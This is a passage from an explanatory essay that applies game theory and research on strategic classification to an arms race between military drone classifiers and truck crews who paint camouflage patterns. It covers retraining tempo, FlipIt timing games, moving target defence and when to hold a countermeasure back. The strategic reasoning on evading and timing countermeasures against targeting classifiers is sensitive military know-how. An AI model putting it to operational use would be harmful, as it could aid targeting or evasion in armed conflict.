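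This works only if the follower knows the proportions but not which model each drone is carrying. A truck crew that could tell would regain the advantage, at least if it had a tarpaulin of the other pattern. The defender could also run both models on every drone. That would find more trucks but raise more false alarms, which the table does not count.

### How speed decides who leads

In the paint game, somebody announces who goes first. On a real road, something else has to set the order, and the best-known account of it comes from research on strategic classification. This field studies classifiers whose subjects change their data to get a better result, such as a loan applicant who opens new credit cards to raise a credit score. Most of its models make the classifier's owner the leader and assume that subjects respond at once. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*,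 Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) let both sides learn gradually and argue that their relative speed decides who leads.

The defender chooses a model, θ, and the opponent chooses how to alter the data, μ. The defender's loss, L(μ, θ), is the model's average prediction error on the altered data. The opponent's loss, R(μ, θ), is low when the model gives the result the opponent wants. The two losses need not be opposites. If the defender leads, it wants the θ that minimizes L after the opponent's best response. If the opponent leads, it wants the μ that minimizes R after the defender's best response. The outcomes of these two cases are the game's two Stackelberg equilibria.

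Time is divided into epochs. The slower side moves once at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then updates τ times before the slower side moves again. A defender is reactive if it is the faster side and proactive if it is the slower one.

A defender who updates faster than the adversary becomes the follower. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their messages once a week. A message written to beat today's filter will face a different filter within hours, so the clicks it gets that week depend almost entirely on how the filter reacts. A sensible spammer therefore acts as the leader and chooses the message that will provoke the most favourable reaction. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammer can study it and respond, and the defender is the leader.

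Zrnic and colleagues do not assume that the opponent calculates all this. They assume only that it has no regret in the long run. Regret is the difference between the loss a player actually suffered and the loss it would have had from the best single choice in hindsight. Against a proactive defender, the opponent's average regret has to approach zero within each epoch, while the model stays the same:

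average of R(μⱼ, θ) over the epoch − min over μ of R(μ, θ) → 0 as τ grows

Against a reactive defender, the average runs over many epochs, and the opponent judges each choice by its loss after the defender's reaction, θᵣ(μ):

average of R(μₜ, θᵣ(μₜ)) over T epochs − min over μ of R(μ, θᵣ(μ)) → 0 as T grows

The main theorems establish which equilibrium each tempo reaches. A proactive defender does not know how the opponent will respond, so it fields a slightly altered model, waits for the opponent to adapt, measures the loss and adjusts the next model accordingly. If the loss after the opponent's response is a convex function of the model, which rules out false low points, and satisfies some smoothness conditions, the defender's average loss approaches its loss in the equilibrium where it leads.

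Total excess loss over T epochs grows no faster than T^¾, so the guaranteed average excess loss per epoch shrinks only as T^−¼, and halving it takes 16 times as many epochs. With six-week epochs, halving the average guaranteed at the 10th epoch would take until the 160th, about 17 years later. This is an upper limit on the excess loss, and a real defender could do much better.

A further theorem allows a fixed number of opponent updates per epoch, as long as there are enough of them and the opponent improves step by step from its previous position. If the opponent instead started every epoch at an arbitrary point, the defender's extra loss would keep accumulating. A workshop that switches from stripes to swirls looks more like this second case.

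A reactive defender must be able to train a model close to the best possible one between any two moves by the opponent. If the opponent also follows a no-regret strategy and its choices depend smoothly on what has happened so far, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the opponent moves first.

### Why both sides may prefer a fast defender

The min-max inequality explains why a defender would want to follow. More surprisingly, the opponent may also prefer that the defender follow. Zrnic and colleagues show this with linear regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class.

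In the simplest version, each subject has a true feature x with mean zero and variance one, and the number to predict is x itself, without noise. The opponent can shift the feature by μ, up to a budget B, and wants a high prediction. The model multiplies the shifted feature by a weight θ, so the opponent gains μθ on average and the defender's loss is

L = ½ [(1 − θ)² + μ²θ²]

Suppose the budget is 2. If the defender leads, the opponent will shift by the full 2 whatever positive weight the defender chooses. The defender does best with a weight of 0.2, which leaves a loss of 0.4. If the opponent leads, it knows the defender will respond to a shift of μ with a weight of 1 / (1 + μ²), so a big shift would make the defender nearly ignore the feature. The opponent's gain is μ / (1 + μ²), which is greatest at a shift of 1, so it leaves half its budget unused.

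| Budget | Leader | Shift | Weight | Defender's loss | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Defender | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Opponent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Defender | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Opponent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With a budget of 2, both sides do better when the opponent moves first, because the opponent holds back when it expects a quick reaction. The order makes no difference with a budget of 1, because the opponent then has no excess to hold back.

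The example depends on the model having no constant term, so that it can only multiply the feature by a weight. With a constant term, the defender could subtract the average shift and predict perfectly, whichever side led. The restraint arises because the model cannot undo the manipulation. The same restraint would carry over to paint only if a classifier had to give up a useful cue, such as colour, to cope with heavy repainting.

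For classification, Zrnic and colleagues use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and let only the subjects that the model should reject shift their data. They prove that in this setting neither side does worse when the opponent leads than when it leads itself. In their simulations with 100 artificial data points, both sides sometimes did strictly better. Each simulation ran for 50,000 epochs, with 200 updates by the faster side in each epoch. With a budget of 2, and with 10 or 50 per cent of the data in the class that the model should accept, both sides had clearly lower losses when the opponent led. With 90 per cent in that class, or with a budget of 1, the order made no difference.

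In a second set of simulations, the opponent could shift its data any distance but incurred a larger penalty for larger shifts. When the penalty was small, both sides did consistently better with the opponent leading and the defender following. When the penalty was twenty times as large, this advantage shrank, and it disappeared when 90 per cent of the data were in the accepted class.

At one epoch a week, 50,000 epochs would take about 960 years. The simulated players also generally preferred the opponent to lead after fewer epochs, but we can infer little from a run this long about how far two armies would get in 20 rounds.

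### How well this fits a war

The theorems need a wide gap between the two speeds, because the faster side has to finish adapting before the slower one moves. The spam filter retrains roughly 80 times for each change by the spammers. A defender with an update delay of 7 days against an opponent who takes 14 days has a good exposed share, but it makes only one correction per round and may still be far from its best response when the next pattern appears. A defender can therefore be faster in the exposed-share model without being "reactive" in the sense of Zrnic and colleagues.

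They also assume that the same game repeats and that the defender can work out the opponent's speed. They suggest that large online companies can estimate it from how fast their data shift. On a battlefield, the data also shift for other reasons, such as snow, new types of truck and shortages of green paint. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) starts from this problem and models the data as a weighted combination of the response to the deployed model and changes from outside. A defender who counts every drop in detection as a countermeasure will overestimate how fast the opponent adapts.

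Zrnic and colleagues let the opponent observe its own loss and the deployed model before each move. Against a reactive defender, the opponent could in principle learn from its loss alone, but a unit that needs hundreds of truck journeys to compare two paint schemes will learn very slowly.

Hiding a model does not necessarily help its owner, though. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) compares subjects who see the current classifier with subjects who respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, where the weight is multiplied by γ for each step into the past. In the worst case, hiding the model multiplies the defender's mistakes. Depending on the conditions, the multiplier is either about 1 / (1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9, or the number of different originals that could be disguised as the same thing.

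Secrecy can hurt the defender because a subject who can see that no disguise will work leaves its data alone, while one who goes by old models may disguise it anyway. The defender then cannot tell which of several originals is underneath. The striped truck whose paint stopped working last month is a similar case. But the result concerns worst cases for defenders who do not randomise, and it assumes that subjects know every past classifier exactly, which no truck crew does. It gives reason to doubt that secrecy always helps, but is little use for estimating how much secrecy helps or hurts a particular army.

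The most important difference between the regression and war is in what the opponent wants. In the regression, the opponent wants a high prediction and does not care whether it is accurate, so both sides can gain from the same order of play. In war, a truck crew wants the classifier to fail, so detection is close to zero-sum, and the result that both sides prefer a fast defender probably does not carry over. Detection isn't exactly zero-sum, because the opponent spends labour on paint without benefiting the defender, and a strike on a civilian van can harm the defender without protecting any trucks.

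Zrnic and colleagues also fix the opponent's speed and let only the defender choose. They acknowledge that if both sides could choose, they would first play a "meta-game" over tempo. If both preferred to lead, both would slow down, perhaps until they stopped interacting. In a nearly zero-sum contest, each side instead tries to be faster than the other.

Faster retraining does not always help in models of this kind. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, describe many banks and loan applicants who gradually copy strategies that earn more than average. Moderate banks accept all good applicants but also accept faked applications. Strict banks catch the fakes but reject good applicants who have not made an extra effort. The example with 85 per cent good applicants can end either with all banks strict and good applicants making the effort, or with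 all banks moderate and the fakers getting their loans. A bank earns 17 per applicant in the strict outcome and 9.5 in the moderate one.

Retraining speed affects which of these two outcomes the players reach, but not the outcomes themselves. When banks and applicants adapt equally fast, 30 per cent of starting points lead to the outcome that is worse for the banks. When the banks adapt five times as fast as the applicants, the share rises to 52 per cent. Fast banks probably relax their standards to win good applicants before those applicants have learned to make the effort, and so accept fakers too.

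Couto and colleagues note that this does not entirely agree with Zrnic and colleagues, and suggest that competition between many institutions may explain the difference. An army's drone developers do not compete for customers, and no group of Russian truck crews corresponds to the good applicants. The narrower lesson that does carry over is that a defender who quickly adopts whatever scores best against this week's data can end up with an outcome it would not have chosen.

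### Why delay can keep both sides circling

At an equilibrium, neither side wants to change, but the two sides may never reach one. In the paint game, developers who cover whatever they last saw will keep chasing the painters from stripes to green and back. With careful learning, the two sides can instead gradually approach the half-and-half equilibrium, but delay can undo this improvement.

Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, prove this for the same game, called matching pennies. Each player keeps a running total of what each choice would have earned and shifts gradually towards the better one. If both players do only this, they circle the equilibrium in widening loops, even without delay. If each also counts its latest result a second time, as a forecast of the next one, the loops shrink and play settles. But if results arrive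 even one step late, the loops widen again.

Whether they widen depends on the sign of a simple expression:

α = m − n + ½

Here m is the delay in steps and n is the number of extra times each player counts the latest result. The loops widen if α is positive and shrink if it is negative. With a delay of one step, α is +½ if players count the latest result one extra time and −½ if they count it two extra times. Players can therefore compensate for a delay by extrapolating further from the newest information, but they must also make smaller adjustments. With a delay of three steps, the step size in the proof is a tenth of what it would be without delay.

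The proof lets the players' "probabilities" go below zero and above one, but Fujimoto and colleagues found the same deterioration in experiments with ordinary probabilities. It also assumes that both players use the same method and learn what their other choice would have earned. The developers could learn this by running an old model on recorded video, but the painters have no recording that shows how a green truck would have fared.

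A defender does not need the opponent to use the same method. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning rule that handles unpredictably changing delays. It limits the defender's regret, which is how much worse the defender does than the best single choice in hindsight. Against any opponent, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than the square root of the sum of T and all the delays. If every result arrives three rounds late, the defender needs about four times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret as without delay. For a drone developer, the best single choice would be the best single model for the whole period, which might be a poor one against an opponent who keeps repainting.

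Updating more slowly is another possible remedy. In its review of earlier work, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that learning can become more stable if the model changes on a different timescale from the data that respond to it. It also distinguishes "greedy" deployment, which releases a new model after every learning step, from "lazy" deployment, which releases one only after several steps. Lazy deployment, however, increases the defender's exposure. Against an opponent who takes 14 days to update, doubling the defender's delay from 7 to 14 days raises the exposed share from 33 to 50 per cent.

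Cycles can also arise among the crews on one side. Suppose a pattern protects a truck better when fewer trucks carry it, because the developers train mostly on the more common pattern. Crews copy whichever pattern had the lower losses, but the loss reports are weeks old. If that pattern is stripes, crews keep switching to it after it has become too common, then all switch back when the reports show the higher losses.

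Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2017), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays*, analyse a general model of this sort. In terms of the example, s is the share of trucks with stripes, s* is the share at which both patterns do equally well, and δ measures how strongly the difference in success depends on s. Without delay, the share settles at s*. With a fixed delay, it starts to oscillate permanently once the delay exceeds

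τ = π / [2δ s*(1 − s*)]

With δ at 2 and s* at 75 per cent, the critical delay is about 4.2 time units. Doubling δ halves the critical delay, so crews who react more strongly to old reports are more likely to overshoot. The swings are small just beyond the critical delay and grow as the delay increases.

Ben-Khalifa and colleagues show that the mixture stays stable if at least half of the results arrive immediately, however late the rest are. Some workshops may learn the results from their own returning drivers the same evening, which would help stabilize the mixture across the whole fleet. *Evolutionary dynamics of the delayed replicator-mutator equation* (2021) finds lasting cycles in several other games, some of which occur only when players occasionally switch strategy at random.

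At the point where oscillation begins, the formulas give a full cycle, from stripes to green and back, four times as long as the delay that causes it. If reports arrive three weeks late, the paint would cycle about every 12 weeks. An analyst who timed that cycle from photographs and mistook it for the adaptation delay would think the opponent takes four times as long to adapt as it does.

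## How often should a defender update when updates are costly and evasion is hidden?

The exposed share leaves out the labour and testing each update requires and the new false alarms it may introduce. Because missed targets are hard to notice, the defender may also make unnecessary updates.

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) introduced a game that computer-security researchers use to study a similar problem. Two players compete for a resource such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any time by paying a fixed cost, and the move always succeeds immediately. Neither sees the other's moves. A player learns who held the resource only by moving, and may find that it paid to seize something it already held.

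For a fielded classifier, the defender holds the resource while no countermeasure works against the model. It moves by updating, and the opponent moves by bringing a new working countermeasure into use. Each player wants a high net benefit:

net benefit = share of time held − cost per move × moves per week

The cost of an update is measured in weeks of having a working classifier, so a cost of 0.2 equals the value to the defender of 1.4 days with one.

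### What a faster schedule buys

Suppose both sides move on regular schedules with random starting days, the defender every D weeks and the opponent every T weeks, and D is no longer than T. The chance that the opponent moves between two given updates is D/T. If it does, its move comes halfway through the interval on average, so it holds the resource for D/2. Its long-run share is therefore D/(2T), which leaves

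defender's share = 1 − D/(2T)

The faster side thus holds the resource for a share of the time equal to 1 minus half the ratio of the slower rate to the faster one. A defender who is slower than the opponent holds it for only T/(2D) of the time, where T is the opponent's interval between moves and D is the defender's. The table shows the results for an opponent who moves every two weeks and a defender who loses 0.2 weeks to each update.

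| Defender updates every | Share of time held | Cost per week | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 25% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 weeks | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 week | 75% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3.5 days | 88% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1 day | 96% | 1.40 | −0.44 |

Updating every week instead of every four weeks triples the share of time the classifier works and is well worth the money. Daily updates would cost more than even a classifier that always worked would be worth. The best interval is √(2kT), where k is the cost per update and T is the time between the opponent's moves, which gives about 6.3 days here. Because of the square root, the defender needs to update only twice as often against an opponent who moves four times as often. But if the opponent moves more often than every 2k weeks, or 2.8 days in this example, the defender does best not to update at all, because each update costs more than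 it gains.

### When one side's moves are cheaper

The opponent can also adjust its schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues work out the pair of regular schedules at which neither side gains by changing its own rate. The side with the lower cost per move makes 1/(2 × the higher cost) moves per week. The other side's rate is that number multiplied by the ratio of the lower cost to the higher one, and its net benefit is zero. The table keeps the defender's cost at 0.2 weeks and varies the opponent's.

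| Opponent's cost (weeks) | Defender moves every | Opponent moves every | Defender holds | Defender's net benefit | Opponent's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 days | 11.2 days | 75% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 days | 2.8 days | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 4 weeks | 2.8 days | 5% | 0 | 0.90 |

The opponent's speed depends on the average time needed to produce a working countermeasure, including time spent on designs that fail. If each striped-truck design takes 0.02 weeks and only one in ten works, a working one takes 0.2 weeks on average. That puts the two sides in the middle row, although comparing an afternoon of painting with a tested software release might suggest the bottom row. A defender who makes working designs rarer therefore slows the opponent even if painting is still quick.

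Fast updating can also make the opponent give up, which for a truck fleet would mean leaving the trucks plain. Between two updates, a countermeasure introduced at a random moment works for half the interval on average. If half the interval is worth less than the countermeasure costs, the opponent loses by trying. The condition is

D < 2 × opponent's cost per move

An opponent with a cost of 0.4 weeks drops out if the defender updates more often than every 5.6 days. The defender then holds the resource all the time and nets almost 0.75, compared with 0.50 in the table. This outcome is unstable if the opponent can return, because once it has quit, the defender can reduce its costs by updating less often. The defender therefore has to commit to the fast schedule and tell the opponent. According to van Dijk and colleagues, this is worthwhile as long as the opponent's cost is more than about 54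 per cent of the defender's.

If the opponent's cost is 0.02 weeks, the defender would have to update every 6.7 hours to make the painters stop, and those updates would cost five times the value of a permanently working classifier. Nobody has measured these costs for paint or retraining, so it is unclear whether this is realistic.

### Why a regular schedule can fail

The calculations so far assume that the opponent cannot time its moves. Suppose instead that whenever it moves, it learns when the defender last updated. If the defender updates on a regular schedule, the opponent can soon predict every future update. If new models arrive every Monday, the painters repaint on Monday evening and keep their advantage for the rest of the week. The defender then holds the resource for almost no time, and with 0.2 weeks deducted for each weekly update, its net benefit is −0.2.

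To drive out such an opponent, the defender has to update at intervals shorter than the opponent's cost, rather than shorter than twice that cost, because a well-timed countermeasure works for the whole interval instead of half.

Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of a thief who tries to log in and finds that the password has changed. The painters can't check for an update this way, but a captured drone may carry a dated software version, and a manufacturer may announce its releases. The painters could work out a monthly schedule from two or three such dates.

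The answer is to make the intervals random in such a way that the last date says nothing about the next. In an exponential schedule, the chance of an update in the next hour is always the same, however long ago the last one was. For an average of one update a week, the defender could run a lottery every hour with a 1 in 168 chance of releasing a model. The opponent's knowledge of past dates is then useless, and its best reply is to move at regular intervals of its own or not at all. If the defender makes λ updates a week on average and the opponent moves every δ weeks, then

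defender's share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λδ)) / (λδ)

If the defender updates at random times, once a week on average, and each move deducts 0.2 weeks of control from the mover's payoff, the opponent does best to move every 5.8 days. The defender then holds the resource 32 per cent of the time and nets 0.12, which is poor but much better than the −0.2 from updating every Monday.

Random updates work less well than regular ones if the opponent can't see the dates. Against an opponent who moves every two weeks, a defender who updates at random, once a week on average, holds the resource 57 per cent of the time, while one who updates every week holds it 75 per cent of the time. Random updates do worse because some come too soon after the last to correct anything, and some gaps are very long. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that when neither side gets feedback, a regular schedule with a random start beats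 any schedule of independent random intervals with the same average rate. Whether to randomise therefore depends on how likely the opponent is to learn the dates.

A compromise is to wait a fixed time after each update, then a random time before the next, which avoids two updates in quick succession. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, this raised the defender's net benefit by between 15 and 140 per cent compared with a purely random schedule. When the opponent's moves cost twice as much as the defender's, for example, the net benefit rose from 0.50 to 0.72. At an update cost of 0.2 weeks, the compromise schedule has a fixed wait of about 3.4 days followed by a random wait that averages 1.6 days. The purely random schedule needs an update every 2.8 days on average to keep the same opponent out.

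### Patching one trick or resetting what the opponent knows

In FlipIt, every move by the same player has the same cost and effect. A defender with a classifier can choose between retraining the model on striped trucks and changing something more basic, such as the sensor. Retraining is usually cheaper, but the opponent keeps most of what it has learned about the model.

Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, built this choice into a game at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory. Moving target defence means changing a system repeatedly so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. PLADD stands for Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender, and it differs from FlipIt in three main ways:

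- The opponent's move takes a random time to succeed. It pays a fixed cost to start an attack and a running cost until the attack succeeds.
- The opponent learns. After its first success, its later attacks take less time on average.
- The defender has two moves. A "take" recovers the resource but leaves the opponent's knowledge and any attack in progress untouched. A "morph" recovers the resource, stops the attack in progress and returns the opponent to its slower, untrained speed.

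A take resembles a patch against one trick. Retraining on stripes restores detection of striped trucks, but a workshop already trying out swirls can continue, and it still knows that unfamiliar patterns can work. A morph resembles the switch from radio to fibre-optic control in Ukraine, after which knowing the frequencies no longer helped jamming crews. For an image classifier, the nearest equivalent would be a model that relies on different features, or a different sensor, so that the adversary can no longer use a captured copy of the old model to learn what will fool the new one.

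Jones and colleagues mostly use an exponential distribution for the time an attack takes, on the reasoning that the attacker makes one attempt after another and each has the same chance of success. This is a fair description of workshops that try patterns at random. If the defender makes regular moves every τ days and attacks succeed at an average rate of λ per day, then

defender's share = (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

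Suppose an experienced opponent needs 10 days on average to find a countermeasure and an inexperienced one needs 100. A defender who makes a take every week holds the resource 72 per cent of the time against the experienced opponent. If the defender makes a morph every week instead, the opponent starts each week inexperienced, and the defender's share rises to 97 per cent. Whether the gain is worth it depends on how much more a morph costs than a take.

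Jones and colleagues compare the two moves by which one makes attacks unprofitable at the lowest cost. They give two worked examples in which a take costs 1 unit of time, a morph costs 3, and an experienced opponent needs 10 units on average. In the table, each unit represents one day. The table also includes the result of the worse policy, calculated with the same formulas.

| Average time to succeed after a morph | Best policy | Net benefit | Net benefit of the other policy |
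|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | Only morphs, every 42.7 days | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 20 days | Only takes, every 5.5 days | 0.82 | 0.74 |

With these costs, the best policy switches abruptly when an opponent's attack takes about 32 days after a morph. Just below that point, the defender does best to make a take every 5.5 days and never morph, and just above it, to morph every 16.5 days and never make a take. Jones and colleagues searched many combinations of costs and speeds with exponentially distributed attack times and found none in which a mixture beat both pure policies.

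The defender's best policy jumps at the threshold, but the two policies have equal net benefits there and similar ones on either side, so a defender who slightly misjudges the threshold loses little. Jones and colleagues suggest mixing the two moves near that point, because doing so barely reduces the net benefit and makes the defender harder to predict. Choosing the wrong policy further from the threshold would lose the defender much more, for instance if an army spent years patching a model when each patch gained it only a few days.

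The jump also depends on the assumptions. In an earlier part of the analysis, with regularly spaced moves, it became more gradual when attacks cost far less than the defender's moves, as may be true of paint. It can disappear under a different distribution of attack times. In one example, an attack was equally likely to succeed at any moment up to 20 units after a morph, or up to 10 once the opponent had learned, and the best policy was to alternate takes and morphs.

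Jones and colleagues did not fit any of these numbers to real attacks, and they say practical use would require doing so. Their more robust finding is that having the morph available added little or nothing in many of the cases they tried. It helped when it cost only slightly more than a take or greatly slowed the opponent.

### How complete is a reset?

A morph in PLADD always erases everything the opponent has learned, but a new image model may not. If developers train it on the same pictures as the old one, it may rely on similar cues, and the same stripes may fool it. The army would then have paid for a morph but gotten only the effect of a take, which leaves the opponent's knowledge intact.

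A defender can make resets easier by preparing several versions and switching between them. *A Stackelberg Game and Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, studies a defender who switches at random among configurations, such as different operating systems, and incurs a penalty for each switch. The opponent always learns which configuration the defender used in the previous round. They prove, for a simplified case, that each additional configuration helps the defender, but by less than the one before. If switching carried no penalty and all configurations were equally likely, the opponent would guess correctly half the time with two configurations, a third of the time with three, and a tenth of the time with ten.

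In that game, an attack works only if it matches the current configuration exactly, but a paint pattern can fool more than one model. If a pattern that fools one model also fools half of the other nine on average, switching at random among the ten leaves the opponent with a 55 per cent chance of success. The defender would have to test new countermeasures against all its versions before counting those versions as separate.

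Moving the detection threshold takes even less effort. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021), a defender switches an alarm's threshold at random to catch attackers who falsify sensor readings. Even a small probability of a low threshold forces the attackers to use attacks with less impact. A drone's software could vary its threshold in the same way, without any retraining, and painters could no longer rely on a pattern that lowers the truck's score only slightly. But the opponent would still know which features matter, and every period with a low threshold would cause more false alarms on civilian vehicles.

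### When the defender's move takes time

In both FlipIt and PLADD, the defender's move takes effect immediately. PLADD adds delay and uncertainty only for the opponent. Assuming an immediate effect suits a server that its owner can reset in minutes, but not a model that takes days or weeks to update.

Later researchers have relaxed many of the original rules, though seldom this one. Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, make the defender's moves visible and keep the attacks hidden. *FlipThem* reviews related versions in which the attacks also take time. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) reviews a game in which a player can feint and take control only after a delay. Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags (2015), in *Games of timing for security in dynamic environments*, object that such games usually keep the cost and effectiveness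 of a move constant over time, although in practice both tend to vary.

In most of the newer games, the defender's move also takes effect instantly. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the regular schedules of FlipIt. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender acts at exponentially distributed random times, but each action still finishes within one unit of time. In *PoolFlip* (2025), Cadet, Boboila and colleagues train software defenders against a varied population of opponents. Against opponents not used in training, these defenders earned an average reward of 32, compared with 14 for defenders trained with a simpler method. Each successful move still took effect in the same step.

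Two games model something closer to retraining. *When to Invest in Security* (2017) includes the time a defender needs to detect an attack and the time needed to react, which together correspond to the update delay. In *CyGym* (2025), a defender decides when to switch on a detector that learns from network data. Waiting gives the detector more data, but attacks in the meantime may contaminate that data. A drone developer faces the same tradeoff when deciding how many pictures of striped trucks to collect before retraining, especially if some of the trucks are staged.

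Adding a delay to the FlipIt arithmetic would not by itself change the long-run share of time each side controls the resource. If the defender orders an update every Monday and each takes a week to arrive, one still arrives every Monday and takes the resource back. Retraining is different because the new model covers only the countermeasures that were in the data when the developers closed the training set. A pattern that first appears a day later is not covered until the next model arrives.

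Let L be the time from closing the training set to fielding the model. A new countermeasure waits D/2 on average until the developers next close a training set, and then works for another L. If D and L together are no longer than the opponent's interval T, then

exposed share = (D/2 + L) / T

If the defender updates weekly and the opponent moves every two weeks, the defender holds the resource 75 per cent of the time when L is zero. When L is one week, that share drops to 25 per cent, the same as for a defender with instant updates every four weeks, and the net benefit falls from 0.55 to 0.05. Updating more often would hardly raise the net benefit, because the best interval is still about 6.3 days, close to the weekly schedule. Each day cut from L raises the defender's share by 7 percentage points.

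Updates can also fail, for example because the new model misses the striped trucks in conditions the test images did not cover. If one update in five fails and L is zero, the weekly defender's share falls from 75 to 64 per cent. In FlipIt the defender knows that it holds the resource right after moving, but a developer who has just released a model doesn't know whether the update worked, and may wait for the next scheduled one while the old countermeasure is still working.

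This makes checking valuable. In PoolFlip, a player can use a "Check" to see who holds the resource, usually at a lower cost than seizing it. A drone unit could similarly have people review a sample of its video for trucks the software missed. Suppose each daily check costs 0.02 weeks and always finds a working countermeasure, and the defender updates only when it finds one. With instant updates and an opponent who moves every two weeks, the defender nets 0.72 instead of the 0.55 from updating every week. If each update takes a week, it nets 0.22 instead of 0.05.

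The advantage shrinks if reviewers also miss the painted trucks, or see too few trucks in a day to notice a change. The advantage also depends on how much of the opponent's activity is visible. A defender who updates only after a successful check makes no needless corrections, but cannot respond to a countermeasure that the opponent has prepared but not yet used.

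## When does it pay to hold a countermeasure or a model back?

An opponent with a working countermeasure may hold it back, because each use gives the defender a chance to learn how to defeat it. For example, if the opponent paints stripes on its trucks to fool a classifier, developers can use pictures of those trucks on the road to retrain the classifier. Holding the pattern back denies them the pictures but leaves the trucks without its protection. The defender has a similar choice with an improved model, since the opponent can learn from captured drones and from its own losses.

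### When a surprise is worth spending

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, saw the same problem in double agents, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes of military routine. Each can surprise an enemy, but using it usually risks revealing how it works. Its owner has to decide whether today's event justifies that risk or whether a more important one is likely to come.

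He illustrates the choice with a dice game in which the player pays to stay in while waiting for a good roll. Waiting for a moderately good roll earns more than taking the first one, but holding out for a very high roll earns less. A player who acts on any roll wins $7 on average, and one who waits for a three or higher wins $8.25. The average falls to $6 for a player who waits for a five or higher, and a player who waits for a six loses $3.

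In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into a computer system, which they call resources. They describe each resource with two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that a resource will still work next time if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the same chance if the owner doesn't use it now. A truck painted with bright stripes to fool a classifier has high stealth in this sense if the developers take months to respond, even though it is easy to see.

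The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using the resource on the present occasion. The owner knows today's stakes but knows only how likely various stakes are in future. A discount factor, w, makes later gains count for less, so at 0.9 a gain one period from now is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today. The owner uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold, T. If G(T) is the average gain on those occasions, the value of the resource, V, is

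V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

The first term covers occasions when the owner uses the resource and may still have it afterwards. The second covers occasions when the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The best threshold is the one that makes V as large as possible. It can also be found by comparing the two choices directly. Using the resource now yields s + wSV, and waiting yields wPV, so the owner should use it when

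s ≥ w(P − S)V

High persistence is a reason to hold a resource back, but high stealth makes immediate use more attractive. The owner should also wait for higher stakes when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. If the stakes never change, waiting gains nothing, so the owner should use the resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

The case histories in the 2014 paper illustrate this logic better than they test it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, relied on four undisclosed software flaws that someone might have patched at any time, which suggests low persistence and a reason to attack early. In 2010 China halted exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other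 suppliers, so China could not use the same pressure again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too soon. However, they inferred stealth and persistence after the events, and when the timing did not fit the model, they treated the mismatch as a bad decision and not as evidence against the model.

### What faster retraining does to the threshold

The stealth of a countermeasure against a classifier is the chance that it will still work next time if it is used now, and it depends on how quickly the defender updates the classifier. Suppose an unused paint pattern has an 80 per cent chance of still working next time. If the pattern is used, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the defender will notice it and field a correction by then, its stealth is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If faster retraining raises the chance of a correction to 87.5 per cent, stealth falls to 0.8 × 0.125, or 0.1.

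Now let the stakes be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 1 − T, and the average gain when using the pattern is (1 + T)/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Stealth | Persistence | Best threshold | Used on | Value to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 69% of occasions | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 60% of occasions | 0.64 |
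| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 85% of occasions | 0.56 |

Faster retraining raises the threshold from about 0.31 to 0.40, so the opponent stops using the pattern on some routine journeys. The defender still benefits, because the pattern is worth a quarter less to the opponent. The effect on timing is modest, and there is none if the stakes are the numbers on a die, as in the main example of Axelrod and Iliev, where the best policy at either level of stealth is to use the resource on a three or higher.

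A higher threshold also doesn't always mean that more patterns survive until an important battle. Between the first row and the second, the chance that a working pattern will still work on the next occasion falls from 52 to 38 per cent. The opponent has become choosier but still uses the pattern more often than not, and the pattern now usually stops working after it is used.

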